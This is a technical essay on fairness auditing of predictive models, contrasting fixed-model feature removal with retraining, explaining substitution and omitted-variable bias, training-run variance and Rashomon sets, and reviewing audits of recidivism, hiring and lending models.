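Tschantz gives an example in which influence and total effect disagree. A model returns *P* + *X*₁, and in the population it scores, *P* causes *X*₁ to equal −*P*. Changing *P* from 0 to 1 while holding *X*₁ at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so *P* has influence. But a person in that population with *P* = 1 has *X*₁ = −1, so everyone scores 0 and the total effect is zero. If the model instead returns *X*₁ alone and *P* causes *X*₁ to equal *P*, then *P* has no influence, but changing it from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1.

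The first of these models is awkward for anyone who wants to fix a model by removing a suspected feature. Replacing *P* by its average would leave a constant plus *X*₁, which is −*P*, so the scores would start to depend on *P* only after its removal. Kilbertus and colleagues work out the general linear case. Suppose the score is λ*ₚP* + λ*ₓX*, and each unit of *P* raises *X* by β. The total effect of one unit of *P* is then

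λ*ₚ* + λ*ₓ*β.

It is zero if λ*ₚ* = −λ*ₓ*β, which makes the score λ*ₓ*(*X* − β*P*). Such a model needs *P* as an input to subtract the effect of *P* on *X*.

For the made-up lender, whose weights are both 0.5, the total effect depends on why income and neighbourhood are correlated. If neighbourhood causes income and β is 0.8, a one-unit increase in *P* raises the score by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 points. Moving our applicant to an average neighbourhood would then raise the score from −1.25 to +0.1. If income instead determines where people can afford to live, the move leaves income unchanged and the score rises only to −0.5, as in the ordinary fixed-model test. A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with both explanations. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a valid causal graph, which correctly shows which features cause which. They also warn against estimating β from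 the observed association between *P* and *X*, because the protected attribute may affect both.

The same disagreement arises when the feature is the protected attribute itself. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object to changing a person's recorded gender while leaving everything that gender affects the same. In their example, a bank's model uses only salary and account balance, and it rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Changing her recorded gender wouldn't affect the decision, since the model doesn't use it. They instead use causal equations to construct a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the decisions for a group of women similar to her with those for a group of men similar to him. Using groups instead of two individuals lets them calculate a confidence interval for the difference,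 which makes it harder to mistake one borderline decision for a pattern.

The interval does not account for uncertainty about the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri say the equations have no ground truth and present them as a view that stakeholders and experts can agree on. A finding against the bank also rests on the moral claim that the bank should answer for a pay gap it may not have caused. An auditor can measure influence by running the model, but a total effect also depends on claims about society that can't be checked that way.

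### Recent audits that change a protected attribute

Two recent studies changed protected attributes in models that did use them. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) used records from the US National Institute of Justice to train four kinds of model to predict whether former prisoners would reoffend. Each kind was trained 250 times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every prediction came from a model that had not been trained on that person's record. Joshi then switched each person's recorded race between Black and white, left everything else unchanged and counted the predictions that changed. The paper's text gives the number of records as 250,000, but its counts add up to 25,750 people, of whom 14,801 were Black.

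| Model | Predictions that changed | White people recorded as Black: changed to "won't reoffend" / "will reoffend" | Black people recorded as white: changed to "won't reoffend" / "will reoffend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69 (0.3%) | 13 / 15 | 27 / 14 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 619 (2.4%) | 265 / 0 | 0 / 354 |
| Random forest | 681 (2.6%) | 136 / 153 | 208 / 184 |
| Gradient boosting | 717 (2.8%) | 230 / 48 | 84 / 355 |

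Joshi used McNemar's test to check whether the difference between the number of changes in each direction could be due to chance. It could be for logistic regression and the random forest, but not for the other two models. Surprisingly, being recorded as Black made the favourable prediction more likely in both of those models, even though they predicted "won't reoffend" more often for white people, by 4.9 and 4.7 percentage points.

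By Joshi's counts, if race is removed from linear discriminant analysis by entering the same race for everyone, the group gap widens from 4.9 to 7.3 points, whether that race is Black or white. The race input was narrowing the gap that the other inputs produced, so race has a negative model-level effect of about 2.4 points.

The swap doesn't establish that these models may show "reverse discrimination", as Joshi suggests. Inputs such as prior arrests may instead overstate the risk for Black people, and the weight on race may partly correct that error. The counts also can't be used to predict what would happen if Joshi trained the models without race. The algorithm could then change the weight on prior arrests, and the gap might be larger or smaller than 7.3 points.

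Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, gives everyone the same baseline value instead of swapping. Barach trained one logistic regression on American census records, as a stand-in for a hiring system, and another on COMPAS, a widely used data set of criminal defendants. The first used sex, race and being over forty as protected attributes, and the second used race. Barach then reset these attributes to the values of the privileged groups and checked which decisions changed. On records held back from training, 8.0 percent of 14,653 census decisions changed and 2.7 percent of 1,584 COMPAS decisions did. (With so few COMPAS records, sampling error alone is about 0.8 percentage points either way.)

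The COMPAS result is the easier one to interpret. Barach's figures imply that about 77 percent of white defendants and 49 percent of Black defendants received a favourable prediction. After the reset, the figure for Black defendants rises to about 54 percent, so the gap falls from 27 points to 23. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs that the audit treated as legitimate but that correlate with race.

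The census result is harder to trust. If Barach had set every attribute to the value the model favours, every changed decision should have gone from rejection to acceptance. Nearly all the COMPAS changes did, but in the census data, where 8.0 percent of decisions changed, only 0.9 percent went in that direction. The reset also lowered men's scores by 7.5 points on average, although their sex was already at the baseline. Age may be the reason, because Barach counts people over forty as disadvantaged. Older people often earn more, so resetting their age could lower their scores.

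Barach's argument for this baseline also fails. Barach warns that replacing protected attributes by their average could show bias in a model that doesn't use them. But in the paper's own formula for a linear model, the change in score is the attribute's weight times its distance from the baseline, so if the weight is zero, the change is zero under any baseline. A better reason for using the privileged group is that the result is easy to explain to a rejected applicant, because it compares their score with the one the same model would have given to an otherwise identical member of that group.

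Joshi and Barach both trained their own models and included race among the inputs. A lender that leaves race out would pass either audit with no changed decisions, whatever its model had learned from ZIP codes. The 23-point gap that remains in the COMPAS data is also specific to one set of weights, fitted with race as an input. If Barach had trained the model without race, it might have put more weight on prior offences, and the gap could have moved back towards 27 points.

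## Retraining without the feature

For a retraining test, the auditor needs the training data, the code that turned those data into a model, and usually the developer's help. Statisticians such as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call the procedure *leave-one-covariate-out*, a covariate being their word for a feature. In an audit, the steps are:

1. Delete the feature's column from the training data, along with everything computed from it.
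2. Rerun the whole pipeline, from cleaning the data to producing the final model.
3. Reset the decision threshold by a rule stated in advance.
4. Score the same held-out people with both models, using people who appear in neither model's training data, and compare the results.

It helps to first retrain the model with all the original columns. If the result isn't close to the model in use, some step is missing from the documentation, and any difference that appears after removing the feature might come from that step.

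Removing a feature from the training data also means removing any columns calculated from it. A lender that removes ZIP codes, for example, must also remove the distance to its nearest branch and the average default rate in each area if it calculated them from ZIP codes. A column that merely correlates with ZIP code, such as income, should stay, because the test is supposed to show whether the algorithm can use it as a replacement.

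A retrained model's accuracy depends on what information remains in the data. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained a classifier on the rest. When they deleted scattered pixels, the new model was still right 71 percent of the time, because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. When they deleted a solid rectangle of the same area, it was right 28 percent of the time. They chose what to delete at random both times, so the difference reflects the data and not how the original model worked.

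Before retraining, an auditor can replace the column with simulated values that fit each person's other features, instead of deleting or shuffling it. In a simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, this method and deletion ranked the features in the same order, so the choice between them may not matter much.

### What the lender would have done instead

The retraining test compares the lender with a hypothetical one that never had the feature. The auditor has to assume what that lender would have done, and the assumption can change the result.

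The first made-up lender's score is 500 + 2 × income + 40 for applicants in the north. Suppose its algorithm is ordinary linear regression and incomes have a standard deviation of about 24.5. Without the district column, the algorithm shifts some of the district's weight onto income, so the weight on income rises from 2 points per thousand dollars to 2.5. The group gap falls from 60 points to 18 × 2.5 = 45, so the algorithm-level effect is 15 points.

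Now suppose the records also show whether each applicant banks at a northern branch, which matches the district for nine applicants in ten. The lender's pipeline includes *feature selection*, a step that picks which features to use, and this step left out the branch because it added nothing once the district was known. When retraining without the district, the auditor can either keep the rest of the original feature list, which leaves the branch out, or repeat the selection, which adds the branch and restores part of the gap.

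| Without the district, the lender would have | New score | Group gap | Algorithm-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept its other features | 487.5 + 2.5 × income | 45 | 15 |
| selected its features again | 491 + 2.24 × income + 26 (if northern branch) | 53 | 7 |
| bought data that match the district exactly | 500 + 2 × income + 40 (if the new data indicate north) | 60 | 0 |

*Tuning*, the choice of settings such as how many successive splits a decision tree may have, raises the same problem. To recover the district, the retrained model might need to combine several features, which would require a deeper tree than the original model needed. If the auditor keeps the old settings, the test will understate how well the algorithm can do without the feature. Repeating both selection and tuning is usually better, because they are part of how the lender turned its data into a model.

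The last row of the table is harder to deal with, because retraining on the existing data cannot show whether the developers would have bought other data to replace the feature. Development memos or the features that competing lenders use might show this. Without such evidence, the auditor can report the effect with and without a plausible replacement.

The tester must also choose a threshold. Suppose the lender approves the top half of applicants and incomes follow a bell curve within each district. The original model then approves 74.1 percent of group A and 25.9 percent of group B, a difference of 48.2 points. If the model retrained on income alone also approves half of applicants, it approves 66.8 percent of group A and 33.2 percent of group B, a difference of 33.7 points.

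But the new model is less accurate, so at the same approval rate more of the approved borrowers will default. To keep its old default rate, a lender would have to approve fewer people. If it approved 30 percent, the two groups' approval rates would be 43.8 and 16.2 percent, a difference of 27.6 points. The feature's measured effect would grow from 14.5 points to 20.6, although the retrained model would still rank the applicants the same way.

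Employment audits often report the ratio of approval rates instead, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Group B's approval rate is 35 percent of group A's under the original model. After retraining, it is 50 percent of group A's with a threshold that approves half, but only 37 percent with one that approves 30 percent. By this measure, the stricter threshold cancels most of the improvement.

The same thing happened in a real audit without retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict who was employed, and ran it in a lower-precision format that companies use to save computing power. At an unchanged cutoff, the lower-precision version selected 54 percent of people instead of 45. The difference in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, below the audit's limit of 5, so a model that had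 failed now passed. When they selected the same number of people as before, it failed again. The change was small enough that sampling error could explain the different verdicts. Zhang and Chu had fixed their thresholds before scoring any test records, which at least prevents an auditor from choosing the rule that gives the preferred answer. An auditor who retrains can also fix thresholds in advance, and report results at both an equal approval rate and an equal default rate.

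### Two runs of the same algorithm

Comparing one model trained with the feature to one trained without it can mislead, because two models trained on the same data can also score people differently. Many algorithms start from random weights or process the records in a random order. Ordinary linear regression always returns the same formula from the same data, but it would have returned a different one if the lender had happened to collect data on different borrowers.

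Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much this matters for individuals. They drew 101 random samples from the training records of the COMPAS data set, trained a model called a random forest on each, and had all 101 models classify the same held-out defendants. Their measure is *self-consistency*, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If *B*₁ of *B* models predict reoffending and *B*₀ do not, it is

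1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The score equals 1 if every model agrees and about 0.5 if they split evenly. About half of the defendants scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which sample the algorithm received. The disparities in error rates between groups were still small on average. On an older version of the American census income data, most people scored above 0.9, but the predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

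By comparison, a fixed model hardly varies. Zhang and Chu ran an unchanged 4-billion-parameter language model with faster, less exact arithmetic, which changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. An auditor testing a fixed model can usually ignore variation this small, but retraining requires accounting for the larger variation that Cooper and colleagues found.

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used partly synthetic hospital records to simulate choosing patients for a care programme with a fixed number of places. They produced hundreds of almost equally accurate models in each of four ways, such as resampling the training data or restricting the features. Two models chosen at random gave a patient the same outcome about 95 percent of the time. With 250 places for 1,000 patients, this means that two models would give about 25 of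 the places to different people.

Despite this variation, between 10 and 30 percent of the qualified patients, depending on the method, didn't get a place under any of the models. Even in the least discriminatory selection that the models produced, the Black patients chosen had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients chosen, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. Other selections with just as many qualified patients would have removed this disparity, but none of the models produced them.

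Group gaps can also vary between training runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audio, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines things like the order of the recordings. On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. For Black speakers in a different test set, the error rates differed by up to 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the effect of the random seed.

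They also compared the seed with a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8 percent. For gender and age, however, compression mattered far more than the seed, and with 960 hours of more varied audio the seed lost most of its influence. An auditor therefore can't use a figure for training noise from another study and has to measure it on the system being audited.

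### Retraining many times

The control for this variation is to train many models with the feature and many without it, and then compare the two sets. If *r* stands for everything random in a training run and *G* for the group gap on the held-out people, the algorithm-level effect becomes a difference between two averages:

average of *G*(*a*(*D*, *r*)) − average of *G*(*a*(*D*₋P, *r*)).

The auditor can reduce the noise by training models in pairs, one with the feature and one without, using the same sample of borrowers and the same seed for both.

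How many runs this takes depends on how much the gap varies. Suppose the made-up lender's gap has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The difference between two unrelated runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, and it will exceed 1.96 times that, or 13.9 points, only one time in twenty by chance. Ginjala and colleagues use the same rule, 2.77 times the standard deviation, to say when two single-run systems really differ. By this standard, one pair of models would barely detect the 15-point effect in the table above and would probably miss the 7-point one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 7 points, the auditor needs about eight models of each kind, or fewer if the pairing works well. (The standard deviation is itself an estimate. Ginjala and colleagues, who had six runs, treat their own figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.)

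Changing only the seed is not enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) trained decision trees with many different settings and seeds, and found that varying these without also varying the training data greatly underestimated how often models disagree about a person. Results from Jain and colleagues are consistent with this. In one of their settings, 997 models trained on resampled data produced 997 different selections of patients, while 959 models that differed in the order of the data produced only 75. The 959 were snapshots from successive stages of training, not separate runs, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. An auditor who varies only the seed learns how the algorithm behaves when trained on this lender's actual borrowers, but not how it would behave if trained on other, similar borrowers.

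The auditor can compare how often each set of models approves a given person. An applicant whom 90 of 100 models approve with the feature, but only 40 of 100 without it, has clearly gained from the feature. If the figures are 55 and 50, one model from each set could easily disagree about the applicant in either direction, and that disagreement would mean very little.

The lender's model is also only one of many that the same training process, with the feature included, could have produced. If its gap is 60 points but models trained in the same way average 52, then 8 points of its gap come from chance in training. Comparing the lender's model with the average model trained without the feature would wrongly attribute those 8 points to the feature.

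If people make the final decision, a change in the score may not change the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions in which reviewers see scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. An auditor could use the same design to compare a model trained with the suspected feature to one trained without it.

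### The range across equally good models

Repeated training shows which models one algorithm tends to produce. Fisher and colleagues instead consider every model of a given type that predicts almost as well as a chosen reference model, whether or not any algorithm would have found it. This collection is known as the *Rashomon set*, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. For a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*_ref and a tolerance ε, it contains every *f* in *F* with

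*e*_orig(*f*) ≤ *e*_orig(*f*_ref) + ε,

where *e*_orig is the ordinary expected loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. If the top of the range is low, no good model of this type depends much on the feature. If the bottom is high, every good model has to.

The range can be wide, as in the example with two identical features. Any weights *w* on *X*₁ and 1 − *w* on *X*₂ predict the outcome perfectly. Scrambling *X*₁ raises the average squared error by 800*w*², so with weights between 0 and 1, reliance on *X*₁ ranges from 0 to 800. The range for *X*₂ is the same.

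A model must rely on at least one of the two features to predict well, but the two ranges don't show this when taken separately. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore record each good model's reliance on all its features together. In this example, each model is plotted as a point, and the points form a curve along which reliance on one feature falls as reliance on the other rises.

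Like model reliance, model class reliance concerns accuracy, so it can't predict a group gap. The lender's two retrained models in the table above both ignore the district, but one has a gap of 45 points and the other 53. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that developers should deliberately search the Rashomon set for fair models instead of accepting whichever one they happen to get. Fisher and colleagues can calculate the range of model reliance for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but calculating it for neural networks remains an open problem.

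Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and produced the scores in the data set of the same name. Its formula is secret, but the scores of many defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The researchers used data on 3,373 people recorded as African-American or Caucasian, 500 for training and the rest for testing. Their models predicted each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They counted a model as good if its loss was at most about 10 percent above the reference model's.

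| Features | Model reliance of the reference model | Loss ratio after retraining without them | Model class reliance | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.87 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The retrained model without race and sex was slightly better than the original at predicting new people's scores, which can happen with only 500 training records. Neither that result nor the reference model's 1.09 rules out another good model that relies heavily on race and sex. The range limits how heavily such a model could rely on them, since scrambling the two features raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56 percent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score, and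 a smaller role than the other three features. The ranges for the two groups of features don't overlap, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Outsiders can't check this assumption. Scrambling race also leaves each person's prior offences in place. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the effect on the score counts as reliance on prior offences. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. The study is therefore decent evidence that COMPAS scores don't depend mainly on race and sex given a person's record, but it can't show how large the racial gap would be if the developer had built the tool without some of its inputs.

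### When the auditor can't retrain

Many auditors are in a similar position. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. The college supplies student records and receives scores, but the contract generally prevents it from seeing or changing the training procedure, the model's structure or its parameters.

A college can still run a fixed-model test if the vendor lets it submit altered records. It can also ask the vendor to do the retraining. The college would specify the feature to remove, the threshold rule, the number of runs and the held-out students, and the vendor would return scores without revealing the model. The college would have to place some trust in the vendor, but it could partly check the work using the dry run with nothing deleted, whose scores should resemble those it already receives.

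Some colleges use platforms that choose an algorithm automatically. The data scientists McConvey and colleagues describe couldn't adjust the algorithm their platform selected, but they could add features to the data. If they could also leave a feature out, they could run a retraining test without seeing the algorithm.

An auditor who can't get the vendor's model retrained but has records of outcomes can train new models with and without the feature. Comparing them shows what a similar algorithm would do with the auditor's data. The result applies to the vendor's model only to the extent that the vendor's algorithm and data are similar to the auditor's, which the auditor may be unable to check.

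An auditor who has only the vendor's scores can fit a *substitute model* to them, as Fisher and colleagues did with COMPAS. One method that McConvey and colleagues tested also trains substitute models on the college's own data. Leaving the suspected feature out of the substitute still tests the fixed model, despite resembling retraining, because the substitute only imitates the vendor's scores.

This makes no difference for the made-up lender. If the auditor regresses its scores on income alone, using the original borrowers, the weight on income is 2.5, as in the retraining test. Ordinary linear regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with income, so the scores and the real outcomes give the same slope. The slopes can differ if the auditor uses different people or if the vendor's algorithm isn't ordinary linear regression. The substitute then shows how well the other features can reproduce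 the vendor's scores, but not what the vendor's algorithm would have learned without the feature.

Almost no auditor can afford to train a large language model from scratch, and the training text has no column to delete, because statements about neighbourhoods and the people who live in them are scattered throughout it. An auditor could still test a fixed model by leaving the suspected feature out of its input. Zhang and Chu turned each person's record into a short text and had the model choose between two answers, and the feature could be omitted from a text like that.

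*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. An auditor can fine-tune some copies of a language model on loan records that include the applicant's address and other copies on the same records with the address removed. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned their speech models because, when they started one component from random weights, the system produced fluent transcripts unrelated to the audio. The released version of that component had been trained on roughly 90,000 hours of recordings, about 200 times as many as in their main experiment.

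Because every fine-tuned copy starts from the same weights, the comparison measures only the effect of including the address during fine-tuning. If the model had already learned to associate certain street names or schools with race, all the copies would start with that association, and it could affect their scores equally. The auditor might then find no difference between the two sets of copies even though the earlier training had a large effect on the gap.

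## Why the two results differ

When an auditor retrains a model without a feature, the learning algorithm can move weight onto the remaining features, a shift called *substitution*. Removing the feature from a fixed model doesn't change the other weights. In a linear model, substitution accounts for the whole difference between the two results.

Take the lender whose score is 0.5 × *X* + 0.5 × *P*, where *X* is income, *P* is the prosperity of the neighbourhood and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that its algorithm is least squares (ordinary linear regression) and that it had enough records to make chance in the training data negligible. The outcome *Y*, a measure of how well each borrower repaid, then follows the same formula:

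*Y* = 0.5*X* + 0.5*P* + noise

If the auditor deletes *P*, the algorithm has to predict *Y* from income alone. Because both features are standardised, the correlation is also a slope: people whose income is one standard deviation higher live, on average, in neighbourhoods 0.8 standard deviations more prosperous. Income therefore predicts 0.8*X* of the missing *P*, and the new score is

0.5*X* + 0.5 × 0.8*X* = 0.9*X*.

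Income's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the extra 0.4 comes from income substituting for the removed feature. In general, if the original weights are *wₓ* and *wₚ* and the slope of *P* on *X* is *b*, retraining without *P* gives *X* a weight of *wₓ* + *b* × *wₚ*.

The first made-up lender fits the same formula. Living in the north was worth 40 points, and each extra thousand dollars of income raises the predicted chance of living there by 0.0125. The weight on income should therefore rise by 40 × 0.0125 = 0.5, from 2 to 2.5, as it did.

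Econometricians call this shift *omitted-variable bias*. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) derives it for a regression of salary on education that leaves out ethnicity, and *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) describes it as the estimate for one variable picking up part of the effect of another. The word "bias" fits if the weight is meant to estimate how much income matters among people in the same neighbourhood, because 0.9 is too high for that. It fits less well if the aim is to predict repayment from income alone, since 0.9 is then the best weight.

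*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* uses the same idea to avoid full retraining. It replaces the feature by its mean and uses the resulting errors to fit a correction to the network's original weights. For our lender, the correction would be the extra 0.4 on income.

### What substitution does to the group gap

Let *dₓ* and *dₚ* be the differences between group A's average and group B's in income and neighbourhood.

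| Model | Score | Group gap | Effect of *P* on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5*X* + 0.5*P* | 0.5*dₓ* + 0.5*dₚ* | |
| Fixed model, *P* replaced by its mean | 0.5*X* | 0.5*dₓ* | 0.5*dₚ* |
| Retrained without *P* | 0.9*X* | 0.9*dₓ* | 0.5(*dₚ* − 0.8*dₓ*) |

The two effects differ by 0.4*dₓ*, the weight that shifts to income times the groups' difference in income. The model-level effect depends on the whole difference in neighbourhoods, while the algorithm-level effect depends only on the part that the groups' incomes don't predict.

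When several features remain, retraining changes each one's weight in proportion to its slope in a regression that predicts *P* from all of them. The total substitution effect is *wₚ* times the group difference in *predicted P*.

The two effects can have different sizes or even opposite signs:

| | *dₓ* = 1, *dₚ* = 1 | *dₓ* = 1, *dₚ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Gap with *P* replaced by its mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
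| Gap after retraining | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model-level effect | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm-level effect | 0.1 | −0.15 |

In the first case, *P* widens the gap in both tests, but the effect is five times as large in one test as in the other. In the second case, *P* widens the gap by 0.25 in the fixed-model test, but access to *P* narrows it by 0.15 in the retraining test.

In the second case, the two tests move group B's average score in opposite directions. If the groups are the same size, group B has an average income of −0.5 and an average neighbourhood index of −0.25. Their incomes alone would predict an index of −0.4, so they live in somewhat better neighbourhoods than other people who earn as little. The original model uses their actual neighbourhoods and gives them an average score of −0.375. A model retrained on income alone in effect uses the predicted index instead, which lowers their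 average score to −0.45. But their neighbourhoods are still below average, so giving everyone an average neighbourhood in the fixed model raises their score to −0.25.

The signs differ whenever *dₚ* lies between zero and 0.8*dₓ*. This seems fairly ordinary, since the disadvantaged group only has to do worse than average on the feature but better than its other features would predict.

Substitution also occurs in real models. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* reports work by Hurlin and colleagues (2026) on credit scoring, where removing a suspected variable and re-estimating the model did not necessarily restore fairness, partly because correlated variables replaced it. Neutralising the variable without re-estimating sometimes did improve fairness. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a model retrained with a penalty on the influence of sex. The model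 stopped depending on sex, but marital status and relationship contributed more to the disparity. This wasn't quite a retraining test, because the column for sex was still in the data, but influence shifted to other variables in the same way.

### Accuracy can't change sign

If the auditor measures accuracy instead of the group gap, the two results can differ in size, but under the same assumptions neither method can improve accuracy. Replacing *P* by its mean in our lender's model adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the average squared error. Retraining without *P* adds only 0.25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09, because income predicts 64 percent of the variance in *P*.

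Retraining can't produce a less accurate model here. With *P* set to its mean, the fixed model uses only income, so it is one of the formulas the algorithm could have chosen, and least squares picks the most accurate of them. But least squares doesn't minimise the group gap, so the gap can be larger or smaller after retraining than in the fixed model.

*Lazy Estimation* concludes that mean replacement can greatly overestimate a feature's importance, but it estimates how much the best possible predictor would lose without the feature, not how much the original model relies on it. In the experiments in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, accuracy also fell far more when the researchers removed inputs without retraining than when they retrained.

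### When the tests agree

The substitution term for the gap, 0.5 × 0.8 × *dₓ*, is zero if any of its factors is zero. If the groups have equal average incomes, the tests therefore agree about the gap, although they can still disagree about every individual. For example, the applicant with an income of −1 scores −0.5 under mean replacement and −0.9 after retraining, regardless of how the groups differ.

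If *P* is uncorrelated with income, a linear algorithm can't use income as a substitute for *P*, so the tests also agree about individual scores. The same is true of any linear model whose removed feature is uncorrelated with all the others.

For flexible algorithms, a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee that the two tests agree. In a city where the poorest and richest people live in the centre and everyone else lives in the suburbs, income may have no correlation with living in the centre, yet predict it very well. A decision tree could recover the missing feature by splitting incomes into low, middle and high, but a straight line couldn't. With a flexible algorithm, the tests agree in general only if the model is *additive* and the removed feature is independent of the others, meaning that they give no information about it. In an additive model, each feature's contribution to the score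 doesn't depend on the values of the others.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give nearly the same condition for accuracy. Under squared error, their population measures of importance coincide only in very special cases, such as additive models with independent features. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) also gives independence as the condition for permutation and exclusion to agree. But *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) shows that even for an additive model with independent features, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by exactly twice as much as leaving it out, because the shuffled values add noise. An auditor who overlooks this could mistake the doubling for substitution. The group gap isn't affected, since the added noise averages out within each group.

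### Averaging over the values that other features predict

The tests can also agree when the features are correlated, if the auditor uses a different removal rule. Conditional averaging takes its replacement values from people with the same other features, and Covert and colleagues prove that, for optimal models, it gives the same result as retraining.

"Optimal" means that the model returns the true average outcome for people with the features it uses. With *X′* for all the features except *P*, the original model is then

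*m*(*x′*, *p*) = E[*Y* | *X′* = *x′*, *P* = *p*],

and the optimal model without *P* is E[*Y* | *X′* = *x′*]. Averaging the original model over *P* among people with *X′* = *x′* gives

E[*m*(*X′*, *P*) | *X′* = *x′*] = E[ E[*Y* | *X′*, *P*] | *X′* = *x′*] = E[*Y* | *X′* = *x′*].

The first step replaces *m* with its definition. The second applies the law of total expectation, by which the average of subgroup averages, weighted by subgroup size, equals the overall average.

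For example, among a hundred borrowers with the same income, seventy might live in a poor neighbourhood, where 60 percent repay, and thirty in a prosperous one, where 80 percent repay. The original model predicts 60 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second, so its average prediction is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 percent. A model trained without neighbourhoods on a hundred similar borrowers, of whom 66 repaid, also predicts 66 percent.

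In the lending model, people with income *x* have an average neighbourhood index of 0.8*x*, assuming both variables follow bell curves. Conditional averaging therefore gives 0.5*x* + 0.5 × 0.8*x* = 0.9*x*, the same formula as retraining. The gap becomes 0.9 in both of the cases above.

Replacing a feature with its mean can approximate conditional averaging, but Covert and colleagues note that this requires the features to be independent and the model to be linear, which are rarely both true in practice.

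The proof covers models trained to minimise squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities). It doesn't cover models trained to minimise absolute error, which predict medians, because the average of subgroups' medians generally isn't the median of the whole group.

Optimality is also more than the result needs. Suppose *h*(*x′*) is the conditional average of the original model and *r*(*x′*) is the retrained model's score. Both are predictions for the same people, so the difference between them is the difference between their average errors:

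*r*(*x′*) − *h*(*x′*) = E[*Y* − *m*(*X′*, *P*) | *X′* = *x′*] − E[*Y* − *r*(*X′*) | *X′* = *x′*].

The two tests agree if and only if, among people with the same remaining features, the two models are wrong by the same amount on average, even if both models are poor. An auditor who knows the outcomes can measure both models' errors and so investigate why the tests disagree.

### What breaks the agreement

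The equality needs well-fitted models and the same population in both tests. Real audits may have neither.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is the easiest failure to calculate. Suppose the lender uses ridge regression and adds 0.2 times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. With both features, the weights are 0.45 each. Conditional averaging then gives income a weight of 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.81, while retraining on income alone gives 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The penalty is larger for one large weight than for two moderate ones, so income substitutes less fully for the removed feature after retraining. Retuning the penalty might reduce the difference.

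**A restricted model class** can prevent substitution altogether. In an example from Tschantz, the outcome equals the protected attribute *T*, which is the product of two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A third feature, *X*₃, is a noisy copy of that product. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independently −1 or +1 with equal chances. A linear algorithm can't multiply features, so it puts all its weight on *X*₃, which an algorithm that could multiply them wouldn't need. If the auditor deletes *X*₃ and retrains, the new model gives everybody the same score, because neither remaining feature predicts anything on its own. The gap disappears, so retraining attributes all of it to *X*₃. Conditional averaging leaves the gap unchanged, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ together determine the average of *X*₃, so that test attributes none of the gap to *X*₃.

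**Small samples** cause a milder version of the same problem. If our lender has only 50 past borrowers, the slope of neighbourhood on income in its records could easily be 0.7 instead of 0.8, since the standard error is about 0.085. Even if the original weights were exactly 0.5 each, retraining on those records would give income a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, while conditional averaging over a large pool of applicants would give 0.9.

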